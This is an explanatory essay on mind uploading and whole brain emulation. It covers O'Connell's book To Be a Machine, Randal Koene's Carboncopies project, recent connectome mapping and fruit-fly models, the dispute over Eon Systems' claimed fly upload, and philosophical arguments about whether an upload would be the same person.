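# Mark O'Connell on mind uploading, Randal Koene and whole brain emulation

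## O'Connell's book and Randal Koene's project

In his book *To Be a Machine* (2017), the Irish writer Mark O'Connell reports on transhumanism, a movement whose members want to use technology to escape the limits of the human body, especially death. Some of them hope to do this by moving human minds from brains into computers, which is popularly called mind uploading. O'Connell's main guide to the idea is Randal Koene, a Dutch neuroscientist and the founder of Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes the research uploading would need.

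On 30 April 2018 the book, O'Connell's first, won Britain's £30,000 Wellcome Book Prize, which aims to bridge literature and science. According to the news report *Cyborg-lit* (2018), O'Connell visited cryonics labs, Silicon Valley companies and cyborg start-ups for the book. He writes in the first person, as a sympathetic sceptic. In an interview on *Mark O'Connell*, the author page of his American publisher, Penguin Random House, he said he shared the transhumanists' "almost childish horror that we get old and die", and that the birth of his son had sharpened it. *Lives of the Immortalists*, Olga Rachello's review in The New Atlantis, quotes him as saying "I am not a transhumanist" and, a line later, admitting to a "basic sympathy" with the movement's premise that human existence is a suboptimal system.

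O'Connell told The Millions in *Mark O'Connell Doesn't Want to Be a Cyborg* (2017) that he had also wanted to be persuaded, but he never was. Although the people came to seem more human to him as he went on, existence as disembodied data still struck him as "a fate literally worse than death".

Reviewers disagree about how well this method works. Dillon (2017), in a review also titled *To Be a Machine*, admires how O'Connell uses his relative lack of technical knowledge to get people to confide in him. Nicole Clark, in *To Be a Machine by Mark O'Connell* (Los Angeles Review of Books), thinks his subjects come out as caricatures. Either way, the book is more useful for understanding why people want to upload themselves than for judging whether uploading is possible.

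### The terms

In Dublin Review of Books' *Thinking Machines* (2017), the reviewer Matthew Parkinson-Bennett quotes O'Connell's definition of transhumanism as the belief that people "can and should" use technology to steer the evolution of the species, end ageing as a cause of death, augment bodies and minds, and merge with machines. Most of these projects repair or extend the body, but uploading would do without it.

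Whole brain emulation is the technical proposal underneath. It means running a model of a particular brain, detailed enough to do what that brain does, on other hardware. The standard account comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and it separates emulation from mere simulation with some care. Suppose a system has a state x, which changes from moment to moment by a rule f that also takes in the inputs I, and which produces an output O by a rule g:

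x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

One system simulates another if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the other only if the internal rule by which its state changes is also the same, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. An actor who has perfected someone's manner simulates that person, but an emulation would also have to produce the manner by the same internal process.

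Sandberg and Bostrom admit that no brain model could meet the strict version. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until the copy and the original behave differently. They suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's background noise. The copy would then do something the original might have done.

Mind uploading is the hoped-for transfer of a person's mind to a computer by means of whole brain emulation. The two terms are often used as synonyms, but "mind uploading" implies that the person survives the transfer, and an engineer could build an emulation without accepting that claim. Both depend on substrate independence, the claim that a mind could run on materials other than brain tissue.

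### Koene and Carboncopies

Koene is the son of a particle physicist. At 13, according to Popular Science's 2014 profile *The Neuroscientist Who Wants To Upload Humanity To A Computer*, he read Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars*, whose characters wait between lives in the memory banks of a central computer. He first studied physics because he thought he would need to reconstitute patterns of atoms, but changed course when he decided that a digital brain would be enough. He took a master's degree in electrical engineering at Delft, then a doctorate in computational neuroscience at McGill University in Montreal, on how the brain acquires memories and moves them into long-term storage. At McGill he was guarded about his reasons for studying the brain. In a review also titled *To Be a Machine*, Aiden O'Reilly's website quotes O'Connell as writing that Koene feared "being taken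 for a fantasist or an eccentric".

While at Delft in 1994, Koene found an online discussion group whose members argued over what to call their subject and eventually settled on "whole brain emulation". The origin of the phrase is a little unclear. The biography accompanying Muehlhauser's (2014) interview, *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, says that Koene proposed it in 2000. Koene's website, *hello, world!*, credits a small group of pioneers at around that date.

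In 2008, after a research post at Boston University, Koene became director of neuroengineering at Fatronik-Tecnalia, a large private research organisation in Spain, where he stayed for two years. His website attributes the disappointment to the financial crisis, but he complained to Popular Science that his employers took no risks and had no real interest in brain emulation. In 2010 he moved to Silicon Valley to work for Halcyon Molecular, a nanotechnology start-up. That year he also founded Carboncopies with the physicist Suzanne Gildert, who had left by the time East Bay Express profiled Koene in 2012.

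By then he had taken part in the meeting that produced the field's main reference document. Oxford Martin School's *Workshop* page dates the meeting to 26 and 27 May 2007. Thirteen participants, including specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing, discussed what emulation would require and deliberately left aside theory of mind, personal identity and ethics. Sandberg and Bostrom's resulting report, subtitled *A Roadmap*, appeared in 2008.

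Koene does not think it was one. He told Muehlhauser that the report dealt almost entirely with scanning the brain's structure and neglected system identification, the engineering practice of recording the signals that enter and leave a component whose workings are unknown, then deriving a function that turns the inputs into the outputs. He plans to divide the brain into pieces small enough to analyze this way, model each, and reconnect the models. As proof of principle he cites Theodore Berger, a biomedical engineer whose team made a chip that stood in for part of a rat's hippocampus during a memory task. "The entire brain is nothing more than just many, many different individual circuits," he told Popular Science. That is a large extrapolation from one circuit in a rat, and it assumes that nothing important is lost when the brain is divided into pieces.

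The plan does have the attraction of not requiring a theory of the mind. In East Bay Express, Koene uses the analogy of a bricklayer who could never design a bridge but might copy one brick by brick.

Much of Koene's work consists of finding researchers who are already developing the parts that whole brain emulation would need. He showed Popular Science a chart that placed researchers who were "onboard" in an inner ring and those who merely had compatible goals in an outer one. Some in the field keep their distance. Jose Carmena, a Berkeley neuroscientist who spoke at a congress Koene had helped to organise, told the magazine that the two camps shared only goals "along the way", such as recording from as many neurons as possible.

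Carboncopies now has nearly 100 team members, according to its newsletter, *Carboncopies Connect* (Carboncopies Foundation, 2025). The foundation runs workshops and journal clubs, and helps to organise a $100,000 prize for the first team to read a non-trivial memory out of a static map of a brain's connections. It is also writing an ethics framework and revising the 2008 roadmap. It began the revision with an online workshop for some of the original participants (Carboncopies Foundation, 2019). Maps of brain structure have improved so fast that the foundation now thinks the hard part is turning them into models and checking that the models are right, and the revision reflects this change. According to the newsletter, nobody has a validated working model of any brain, even one with only a few hundred neurons.

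Its largest project, the Brain Emulation Challenge, is meant to make such checking possible. The organisers grow a synthetic brain in software and train it to perform a function. They then run virtual experiments on it to produce the kinds of data a real laboratory would collect: electron microscope images, electrical recordings and calcium imaging, all with realistic noise. Contestants must build a working model from the data without being told the function. Because the organisers know exactly what they built, they can score each entry, first on whether it reproduces the intended behaviour and then on how closely its structure and internal dynamics match those of the synthetic brain.

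The design is sensible, but the foundation acknowledges that success on synthetic tissue does not guarantee success on real tissue. A method could score perfectly and still miss biology the organisers left out. The Challenge has also been slow to arrive. In 2026 Carboncopies Foundation still listed its launch among the aims for the coming year. The foundation has meanwhile begun to challenge claims made in its own field. Andregg (2026), the head of the start-up Eon Systems, claimed in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that the company had done so. Carboncopies Foundation rejected the claim in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) and called for agreed standards of success.

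### Minds, CDs and MP3s

O'Connell introduces Koene's idea with a comparison to recorded music. In Rachello's paraphrase, if music can stay the same on a CD or as an MP3, something similar should be possible for minds.

A song can move from a plastic disc to a computer file because it is a pattern that can exist in either. Koene makes the same point with software, describing emulation as "platform-independent code", like a Macintosh program running on a PC. As biological evidence, he told Muehlhauser that after certain kinds of brain damage, another region can learn to carry out the lost function, so the function cannot belong to one particular patch of cells. But because the function moves to other brain tissue, these cases show only that some mental functions don't depend on particular neurons, not whether any could work without neurons altogether.

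The comparison also concerns precision, since an MP3 leaves out much of the original recording, mostly detail that listeners would not notice. Koene's own example, in the Muehlhauser interview, is digital audio in general: no copy is infinitely exact, yet "we can capture what we are interested in". He thinks the brain makes this easier because it has ways of keeping its own signals reliable, such as redundant groups of neurons that carry the same pattern. Muehlhauser raised the objection of the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis, who holds that the brain's most important features arise from unpredictable interactions among billions of cells and so cannot be computed. Koene answered that anyone who insists on atomic precision could not build a Mac emulator either.

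That reply answers the demand for perfection but leaves open how much imperfection is safe. Audio engineers could find out what to discard by playing recordings to people, and nobody has a comparable list for the brain. In its answer to Eon, Carboncopies acknowledges that much remains unknown about how far thinking depends on fine physiological detail, and that an emulation meant for uploading might have to meet tests that outward behaviour cannot fully settle. A recording only has to satisfy a listener, but an uploaded person would also have to have experiences of their own.

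### Sandberg, Johnson and Boyden

Of three other figures in the book, Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 report, has the aim closest to Koene's. Rachello recounts that Sandberg described to O'Connell a "nice scenario" for the human future that culminated in whole brain emulation.

Bryan Johnson, who provides funding, founded the payments company Braintree and then the OS Fund, an investment fund with the creed that "everything in life has an operating system". Koene says he worked with Johnson on the plan for Kernel, a neurotechnology company launched in 2016, and that its ultimate goal was whole brain emulation. Ed Boyden, a neuroengineer at MIT, makes instruments for studying the brain, including much denser arrays of electrodes. These would be useful to Koene whether or not Boyden cares about uploading. Boyden told O'Connell that his team wanted "to solve the brain", and O'Connell,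 as Rachello quotes him, was struck by the verb, which suggested an equation or a crossword puzzle.

### The case in four premises

The argument that O'Connell kept hearing is easier to judge in pieces. It needs four premises:

1. A brain's relevant structure and activity can be captured.
2. A model built from them can do what the brain does.
3. The result would be conscious.
4. It would be you.

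These roughly follow the levels of success defined in Sandberg and Bostrom's report. The lower levels are a complete scan and a database of the brain's parts. A higher level is an emulation that behaves like one particular brain and keeps most of its memories and skills. The highest levels are a "mind emulation", which has experiences of its own, and a "personal identity emulation", whose future the original person could rationally care about as their own. Sandberg and Bostrom decline to examine the highest levels, and say it is not obvious how far success at the lower levels would also achieve them.

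The first two premises are empirical. They rest heavily on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the assumption that below some level of detail the brain's workings no longer matter individually. Computers have this property, which is why one can emulate a processor's logic and ignore the currents in its wires. Turbulent fluids lack it, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if brains also lacked it.

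The last two are philosophical, and people might still argue about both even after a flawless emulation. In its newsletter, Carboncopies takes the position that accurate reconstruction would be enough, in principle, to reproduce a person's mind and "their subjective sense of being". It is more guarded on its roadmap group's page, where it says that a mind could run on artificial hardware *if* consciousness arises from the brain's computational structure and not from its biological medium.

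O'Connell has no scientific background and did not critique the argument in this way. He told The Millions that nothing he heard seemed completely illogical, yet "the end result was always completely insane", and that for a time it tormented him to lack the skills to "rationally pick apart these arguments". He thought someone more scientifically literate should be writing the book. Later he came to think that "perhaps a more literary sensibility is what that topic needs", though he admitted this sounded slightly self-serving.

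This defence works fairly well, but only for part of the subject. A literary writer can notice the assumptions behind the metaphors and ask what sort of person would find survival as data attractive. Those skills don't help with the first two premises, on which O'Connell had to take other people's word. But scientific training would not have settled the third and fourth for him, and his own misgivings are about those two, about whether he could be separated from his body and whether a mind is anything like software. Parkinson-Bennett, who liked the book, still wished that O'Connell would "dig deeper into the philosophical and especially the ethical questions". That seems the fairer complaint, since those questions were as open to O'Connell as to anyone he interviewed.

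## What it takes to copy a brain

O'Connell saw some of this research firsthand. Dillon quotes his description of rodent brains in a laboratory, finely sliced and preserved in glass "like ostentatious servings of neural carpaccio". O'Connell interviewed Boyden, who aims to solve the brain, and a sceptical scientist whom Dillon does not name. The sceptic compared the human brain to a flock of birds or a shoal of fish and thought it had little in common with a laptop.

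The flock comparison makes roughly the same point as Miguel Nicolelis's objection to Koene. A flock's shape comes from all the birds adjusting to one another at once, so no single bird holds it and there is no separate program to extract. This is a fair warning about the software metaphor, but it doesn't show that copying is impossible. Since the 1980s programmers have produced convincing flocks by giving each simulated bird a few rules about its neighbours. These simulations reproduce flocking in general. To reproduce what one particular flock did, programmers would need to know where every bird was and how each one actually reacts to the others. Emulating a brain likewise requires knowing both the layout of the cells and the rules by which they affect one another, and so far researchers have been much better at getting the layout.

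### From tissue to model

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and building a model from both. The MICrONS project has done the recording and much of the mapping for about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, as described in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025).

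Recording has to come first, because mapping destroys the brain. The team showed a mouse film clips and other moving images while a microscope picked up flashes of fluorescence from an estimated 75,909 active neurons. They then fixed the brain chemically and cut the tissue into 27,972 sections, each about 40 nanometres thick. The cutting took 12 days, and people watched the machine in shifts around the clock because losing several sections in a row would have broken the fibres the team hoped to trace. Five electron microscopes then spent about six months photographing the sections.

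Software aligned the images, traced the cells and detected 524 million synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. The volume contains more than 200,000 cells, including 84,035 neurons that the team has separated from their neighbours. But the software makes mistakes, especially with axons, the long thin fibres that carry a neuron's output. One axon can need 100 to 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week. At the time of publication, 1,433 neurons had proofread axons, and some of those axons were incomplete, so most of the wiring diagram is still provisional.

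The next step is to assign each neuron its electrical behaviour. Modellers can treat a neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, or they can represent the individual channels that let charged particles through its membrane. If they have recordings from the animal, they adjust the model until it reproduces them. Otherwise they have to guess from the anatomy, and many different guesses will fit it. Recordings and a wiring map from the same animal are exceptionally rare, and much of the value of MICrONS comes from having both. The team matched 15,439 of the mapped neurons by hand to their recorded activity.

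Finally, modellers run the model and test whether it predicts neural activity they did not use to adjust it. They can also connect it to a simulated or robotic body and compare its movements with those of the real animal. An inaccurate model can pass this second test much more easily than the first.

### What the wiring leaves out

An electron microscope shows where cells meet but reveals little about their molecules, which determine whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next cell, how strong its effect is, and how readily that cell fires. Modellers can partly fill this gap by using software to predict a neuron's chemical transmitter from the look of its synapses, and by counting the synapses between two neurons to roughly estimate the strength of the connection.

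Some signals don't follow the wiring. Neurons release neuromodulators and neuropeptides, chemicals that can spread through the tissue and change how whole circuits respond. Hormones and non-neuronal cells may matter too. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unresolved which details a faithful emulation needs.

Work on the roundworm *C. elegans* suggests that the missing details matter. Researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986, but in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Davy Deng, a doctoral student in Boyden's laboratory, points out that scientists still haven't managed to emulate the worm's brain activity. The size of the problem can't explain this, since the worm has only 302 neurons. Lack of effort may be part of the explanation, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on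 brain emulation. Deng concludes that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information, and wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

In a passage quoted by the Dublin Review of Books, O'Connell raised a different difficulty, that brains "constantly reorganise themselves, both physically and functionally" in response to experience. The reviewer, Parkinson-Bennett, sees this as a practical problem for uploading because a mind extracted from him today might differ from one extracted next year, after he had learned Mandarin.

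It might, but that is equally true of the mind he would have next year if nobody scanned him. A scan only needs to capture the brain at one moment, as long as the model can keep learning afterwards. In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, the scan supplies the state x at a single time, and the rule f must then change the connections as a brain would. O'Connell's point therefore makes emulation harder but doesn't rule it out. The modellers need to know how each kind of synapse strengthens, weakens, appears and disappears, which they can't learn from a still image.

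Zanichelli and colleagues therefore hold that an emulation must capture how the brain's structure and function change over time. Researchers have made some progress. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a study of the elephantnose fish that combined a map of part of its hindbrain with other data to explain how the circuit there learns to predict sensory signals. But that is one specialised circuit, and the best-known whole-brain models still don't learn.

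### Maps and models of the fruit fly

The largest complete maps so far are of fruit flies. In October 2024, a team led from Princeton published the first map of an adult fly's whole brain. The fly was female, and her brain had almost 140,000 neurons and roughly 50 million synapses, according to the university's announcement, which Lab Manager carried.

A male fly's connectome followed in September 2026, and it also included the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In their 2025 preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, Berg, Beckett and colleagues count 166,691 neurons. The software detected 312 million connections, but the team's checks showed that nearly a fifth of its detections were wrong and that it missed nearly a fifth of the real connections. Only 40.1 per cent of the detected connections have proofread neurons at both ends, which gives the 125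 million that Januszewski and Jain report. Proofreading took an estimated 44 person-years.

*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, published in Nature in June 2026, presents a separate map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord. AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (2026) reports that the fly's nervous system has around 160,000 neurons. With several flies mapped, researchers can begin to see how individuals differ, which matters for uploading because an upload is supposed to preserve one individual.

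Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the first female's map into a running model of 127,400 neurons. Every neuron obeys the same two equations:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T, dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage and g is its current input. With no new input, g fades and the voltage leaks back to its resting value, V_rest, of −52 millivolts; T and τ set how quickly this happens. When a connected neuron fires, g changes by an amount proportional to the number of synapses between the two, rising if the connection excites and falling if it inhibits. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. The modellers could freely adjust only one number, the effect of a single synapse. All the differences between neurons come from the wiring and the predicted transmitters.

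They tested the model on feeding and antenna cleaning. When they stimulated its sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in one run out of 100, so the response depended on the real wiring.

The team could check 164 of the model's predictions in living flies, and 91 per cent were correct. This figure makes the model look slightly better than it is, because many of the predictions came from a screen of 106 cell types, only 14 of which made the fly extend its feeding tube when activated. A model that always predicted no response would have scored 87 per cent on that screen. Excluding the screen, accuracy falls to 84 per cent, which is still high for such a crude model.

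The model missed the role of a cell type called Usnea in feeding. When the researchers suppressed a gene needed for making neuropeptides in those cells, the effect was the same as silencing them, which suggests that Usnea relies on these chemical signals, which the model omits. The model also handles inhibition poorly because its neurons stay silent until something stimulates them, and inhibiting a silent neuron changes nothing.

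This is probably the best evidence so far for the second premise, that a model built from a brain's structure can do what the brain does. But it covers only two simple circuits, and the model of the fly doesn't include learning or hunger.

### Eon's fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, where Philip Shiu now works, connected his model to a virtual body and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. In the company's video a fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean its antennae, then walks on and eats, while a flickering cloud of dots represents its brain. In the announcement, which Human Progress reposted as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, the company attributed the behaviour to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics".

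Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. An event in the virtual world, such as dust on the antennae, activates the corresponding sensory neurons in the model, and the activity spreads through the connectome. Eon then reads the firing of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts it into instructions to turn, walk, groom or feed. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses.

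So the brain model helped to select the behaviour, but most of what viewers saw came from elsewhere. The body was NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation with 87 joints. Its walking came from controllers that other researchers had trained to imitate real flies, and Eon modified them only slightly. Eon used a few of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons. It chose by hand how strongly their firing should affect the body, and admits that such choices are somewhat arbitrary. Much of the visual activity shown came from a second model, and Eon described it as somewhat "decorative", with little influence on what the fly did.

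Eon compares its method to predicting a car's movements from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. Such a method can predict where a car will go, but it doesn't copy the car. The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston (2026), in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, points out that in a real fly about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into coordinated leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them. He argues that a short script could replace the connectome and produce much the same video: if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise, walk forward.

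The Carboncopies Foundation similarly objects that a body with built-in walking routines can turn even random signals into movement that looks like a fly's, hiding the brain model's errors. The virtual world was also so simple that there may have been only one sensible thing to do at each moment, in which case we can't tell from the video whether the brain model was making decisions.

The critics are clearly right about the walking. They may be slightly too harsh about the selection of behaviour, since the shuffling test showed that random wiring usually fails to trigger feeding. But Shiu and colleagues had already shown this in 2024, in a model without a body, and the video adds little to that result.

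The dispute is also about the word "upload". Zeleznikow-Johnston takes it to mean that the thing in the computer is, in some sense, that very fly, and so should be able to do everything the fly could. Andregg replied, in an interview with The Verge that Zeleznikow-Johnston quotes, that uploading comes in "different levels". Zeleznikow-Johnston answers that, by that standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon worked on it, and so is any model that uses anatomical wiring. This objection seems right. The wiring came from a real fly, but the model cannot form new memories, and nobody has shown that it kept any old ones. Shiu conceded in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly", and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

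### The digital sphinx

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues posted a preprint showing how little a walking virtual fly proves. They connected a simulation of the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* to a virtual fly's body. The body sent sensory signals into the worm's network, and a separate artificial network translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's leg muscles. The team trained this translator by deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to earn a higher score, and their "digital sphinx" learned to walk.

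A worm has no legs, so its wiring is unlikely to contain instructions for using them, and the skill must have come from the training and the body. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who was not involved, told The Transmitter that even 300 neurons produce activity varied enough for a learning algorithm to map onto a fly's legs.

The comparison with Eon isn't exact. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join its components, but Eon says it trained the walking by imitation learning and set the connections by hand. In both accounts, a trained component outside the connectome produced the gait.

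The same caution applies to more careful work. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the fly's connectome as the controller for a simulated fly and trained it by deep reinforcement learning. The simulated fly moved stably across a range of tasks. But a worm's connectome can also support walking, so stable movement alone doesn't show how much the fly's wiring contributed. Cowley suggests running the same experiment with a randomly connected network. If that works equally well, the real wiring isn't needed to explain the result.

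Behaviour is weak evidence of emulation because it contains much less information than the system that produces it, so many different mechanisms can generate the same few movements. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate this with a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if you asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentioned, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would either find the memory or report that it wasn't there.

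Better tests examine the model's internal workings. Carboncopies wants to know whether a digital fly has the same internal compass as a living one, a pattern of activity that tracks which way the fly is facing, and whether its neurons fire in the same sequences even when it is doing nothing in particular. Researchers could also silence a neuron in both the model and the animal and compare the results, as Shiu and colleagues did for feeding. For uploading, the model would have to pass such tests for a specific individual, including tests of what that individual had learned.

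### How long it might take

In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research center in Seattle, reported an estimate that scientists could emulate the whole brain of a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish in three to eight years. It described human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away". According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, the summary of Zanichelli and colleagues' report, emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars per project.

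These forecasts are not independent. The Allen Institute's article is about the same report, and the report's authors include Shiu, of Eon, and someone who works at the institute. People who choose to work on brain emulation are likely to be more optimistic about it than other neuroscientists, though they also know the obstacles better than most. The estimate for small animals seems plausible, since the maps exist and researchers can record from a large share of the neurons. Success would help show which biological details a model can safely omit, and so whether brains have the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom's proposal requires.

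Mammal brains are much harder to map. The McGovern Institute reports an estimate of 10 to 15 years just to map a mouse's brain. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200–300 million for the imaging and another $7–21 billion for human proofreading. AI has since made proofreading much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues put the full cost of mapping a neuron at about $100 in recent zebrafish projects, down from $16,500 for the original worm. But a human brain has 86 billion neurons, so mapping one would cost $86 billion even at a dollar per neuron. At the rate of the male fly project, proofreading the map would take about 23 million person-years.

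Money and better software could plausibly solve the mapping problem, because preserved tissue can be imaged for as long as necessary. But neural activity has to be recorded in a living brain as it happens. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, roughly 1 per cent of the brain, and nobody has yet recorded every spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once. Zanichelli and colleagues think that physical constraints will prevent recordings of whole mammalian brains for the foreseeable future. This is a problem for Koene's plan to record the inputs and outputs of each piece of the brain.

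Scanners that work from outside the skull don't solve the problem. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project, announced in November, to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The model won't be an emulation of anyone, because the project will measure blood flow and magnetic fields, which are too coarse to distinguish individual neurons.

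Zanichelli and colleagues propose getting round the recording limit by learning from small animals how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, then applying those rules to a map of a larger brain. Nobody can yet do this reliably, even for a fly. The forecast of a few decades for humans depends on someone working out how, so it deserves much less confidence than the forecast for flies.

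## Would the uploaded mind be the same person?

Even if the engineers succeed, and the emulation has your memories, behaves as you would and is conscious, it could still be somebody else. This possibility threatens the fourth premise. The Dublin Review of Books quotes two doubts O'Connell had that bear on it.

O'Connell's first doubt came from a powerful intuition, as he felt "no distinction between 'me' and my body". His second was closer to an argument. He saw a "strange paradox" in the idea of simulating a mind, because it begins in "an absolute materialism", which treats the mind as a product of physical interactions, and ends in "a conviction that mind and matter are separate, or separable".

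### The materialism paradox

Other critics have made the second complaint too. An article in The New Atlantis compares uploading to a voodoo priest capturing a soul in a doll. According to a critical blog post, *Massimo Pigliucci’s pessimistic view of mind uploading* (2014), the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci accuses uploaders of dualism, the belief that the mind is distinct from the physical body.

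Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do and not by what they are made of, have a good reply. A mind could always need some matter and still be separable from the matter it has now, just as a wave on a lake is entirely physical yet leaves behind the water it started in. The blog post, like Koene, compares the mind to software, and argues that uploading requires only the kind of dualism that anyone who runs Windows already accepts.

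So uploading doesn't contradict materialism. But the reply shows only that a mind might run on different matter, not whose mind it would be. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, thinks functionalism is roughly right about consciousness but denies that it settles whether the upload would be the same person. He imagines a molecule-for-molecule twin who has exactly the same kind of experiences. If someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is dead. The two are qualitatively identical (exactly alike) but not numerically identical (one and the same), and being the same person over time is a matter of numerical identity.

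### A likeness and an emulation

The stage version of O'Connell's book shows how loosely people use the word "upload". In October 2020, during the pandemic, O'Connell and the Dublin theatre company Dead Centre presented *To Be a Machine (Version 1.0)* online. Ticket holders sent in videos of themselves watching, laughing and sleeping. The company showed these on tablets fixed to the seats of an otherwise empty auditorium, while the actor Jack Gleeson played O'Connell. Yang's *Where We Die Together in Real Time* describes how backstage technicians controlled the faces. At one point the whole audience laughed in the wrong place, and Gleeson protested that it wasn't supposed to be funny.

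An emulation would respond to the performance, but a recorded face can't understand a joke and runs through the same frames whatever happens on stage. Gleeson resembled an emulation much more closely because he could react. *'Dying … to Connect'* (Radak, 2023) quotes a programme note in which O'Connell described himself as "uploaded into the younger and more compelling substrate of Jack". But Gleeson was reacting with his own brain. The adaptations that followed, at Vienna's Burgtheater in 2021 and in virtual reality in 2023, changed the cast and the medium but didn't emulate anyone either.

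Some hopes of uploading start from records of a person's life, such as videos. According to Dublin Review of Books, the futurist Ray Kurzweil plans to resurrect his dead father and endorses rebuilding personalities from photographs, biographical details and social media. Chalmers thinks a superintelligent AI might be able to reconstruct much of a person from such material, especially if it also had detailed brain images. Without those images, many different minds could have left the same records, so the result would probably be only a very good likeness. It is harder to say whether even a perfect emulation would be the original person.

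### Memory or the body

John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, held that identity follows memory. In the Dublin Review of Books' retelling of his example, a prince and a cobbler swap bodies but keep their memories. The person at the cobbler's bench is now the prince, and if the cobbler had committed a crime before the swap, the police should arrest the man in the palace.

Direct memory is too strict a test of identity, as Thomas Reid pointed out in 1785 with the case of a brave officer. An old man may remember his middle age but nothing of his childhood, even though he remembered his childhood well in middle age. Locke's successors therefore appeal to psychological continuity, the overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character that links a person's earlier and later stages. An upload would seem to qualify, because its memories would come from yours and continue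 from them.

On the bodily view, you survive only if your body, or at least your brain, survives. This is roughly O'Connell's intuition, and many people share it. In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker (2011) describes asking friends and students about the Teletransporter, a thought experiment by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. A machine on Earth destroys your body while recording the state of every cell, and another on Mars builds an exact copy out of new matter. Most of the people Walker asked would refuse to step in.

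Walker, who favours uploading, then changes the incentive by asking people to imagine that a massive stroke tonight will destroy much of their memory and intelligence. Aliens can make a replica of them with healthy arteries, but only one of the two bodies may survive. Most people he asked said they would save the replica, which he takes as a sign that they care more about their psychology than about their bodies. He calls his survey "extremely limited and informal", and the answers are hard to interpret because respondents may have been thinking about what their families would prefer, even though Walker stipulates that the choice must be purely selfish.

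The feeling of being one's body isn't strong evidence either, because virtual reality can change it. *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* (Wiley, 2023) cites experiments in which people in virtual reality come to feel that a simulated body is theirs. O'Connell may be right that he is his body, but he would need a better reason to think so.

### Two people with one childhood

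Chalmers imagines that a scanner reads Dave's brain without harming it, and a computer runs the resulting emulation. He calls the two people BioDave and DigiDave. Both remember Dave's childhood, and both sets of memories derive from it, DigiDave's through the scan. Each could sincerely claim to be Dave.

They can't both be right. If each were identical to Dave, they would be identical to each other:

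BioDave = Dave, DigiDave = Dave, therefore BioDave = DigiDave

But BioDave could be eating lunch while someone switches DigiDave off, so they are two people.

Perhaps only BioDave is Dave. Most people would say so, because he has Dave's body. But then it is hard to see how destroying the brain during the scan could turn DigiDave into Dave. The data, the computer and the emulation would all be the same, and the only difference would be BioDave's absence. On this reasoning, a destructive scan kills Dave and creates someone who mistakenly believes he is Dave.

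Pigliucci, who replied to Chalmers in *Mind uploading* (Pigliucci 2014), reaches the same verdict. According to the blog post, he finds it self-evident that Captain Kirk dies whenever he uses the transporter in *Star Trek*. If so, destructive uploading would be suicide. He may be right, but the claim can't be self-evident when professional philosophers disagree about it. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 of them in which 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that people survive teletransportation, and 31 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that they die.

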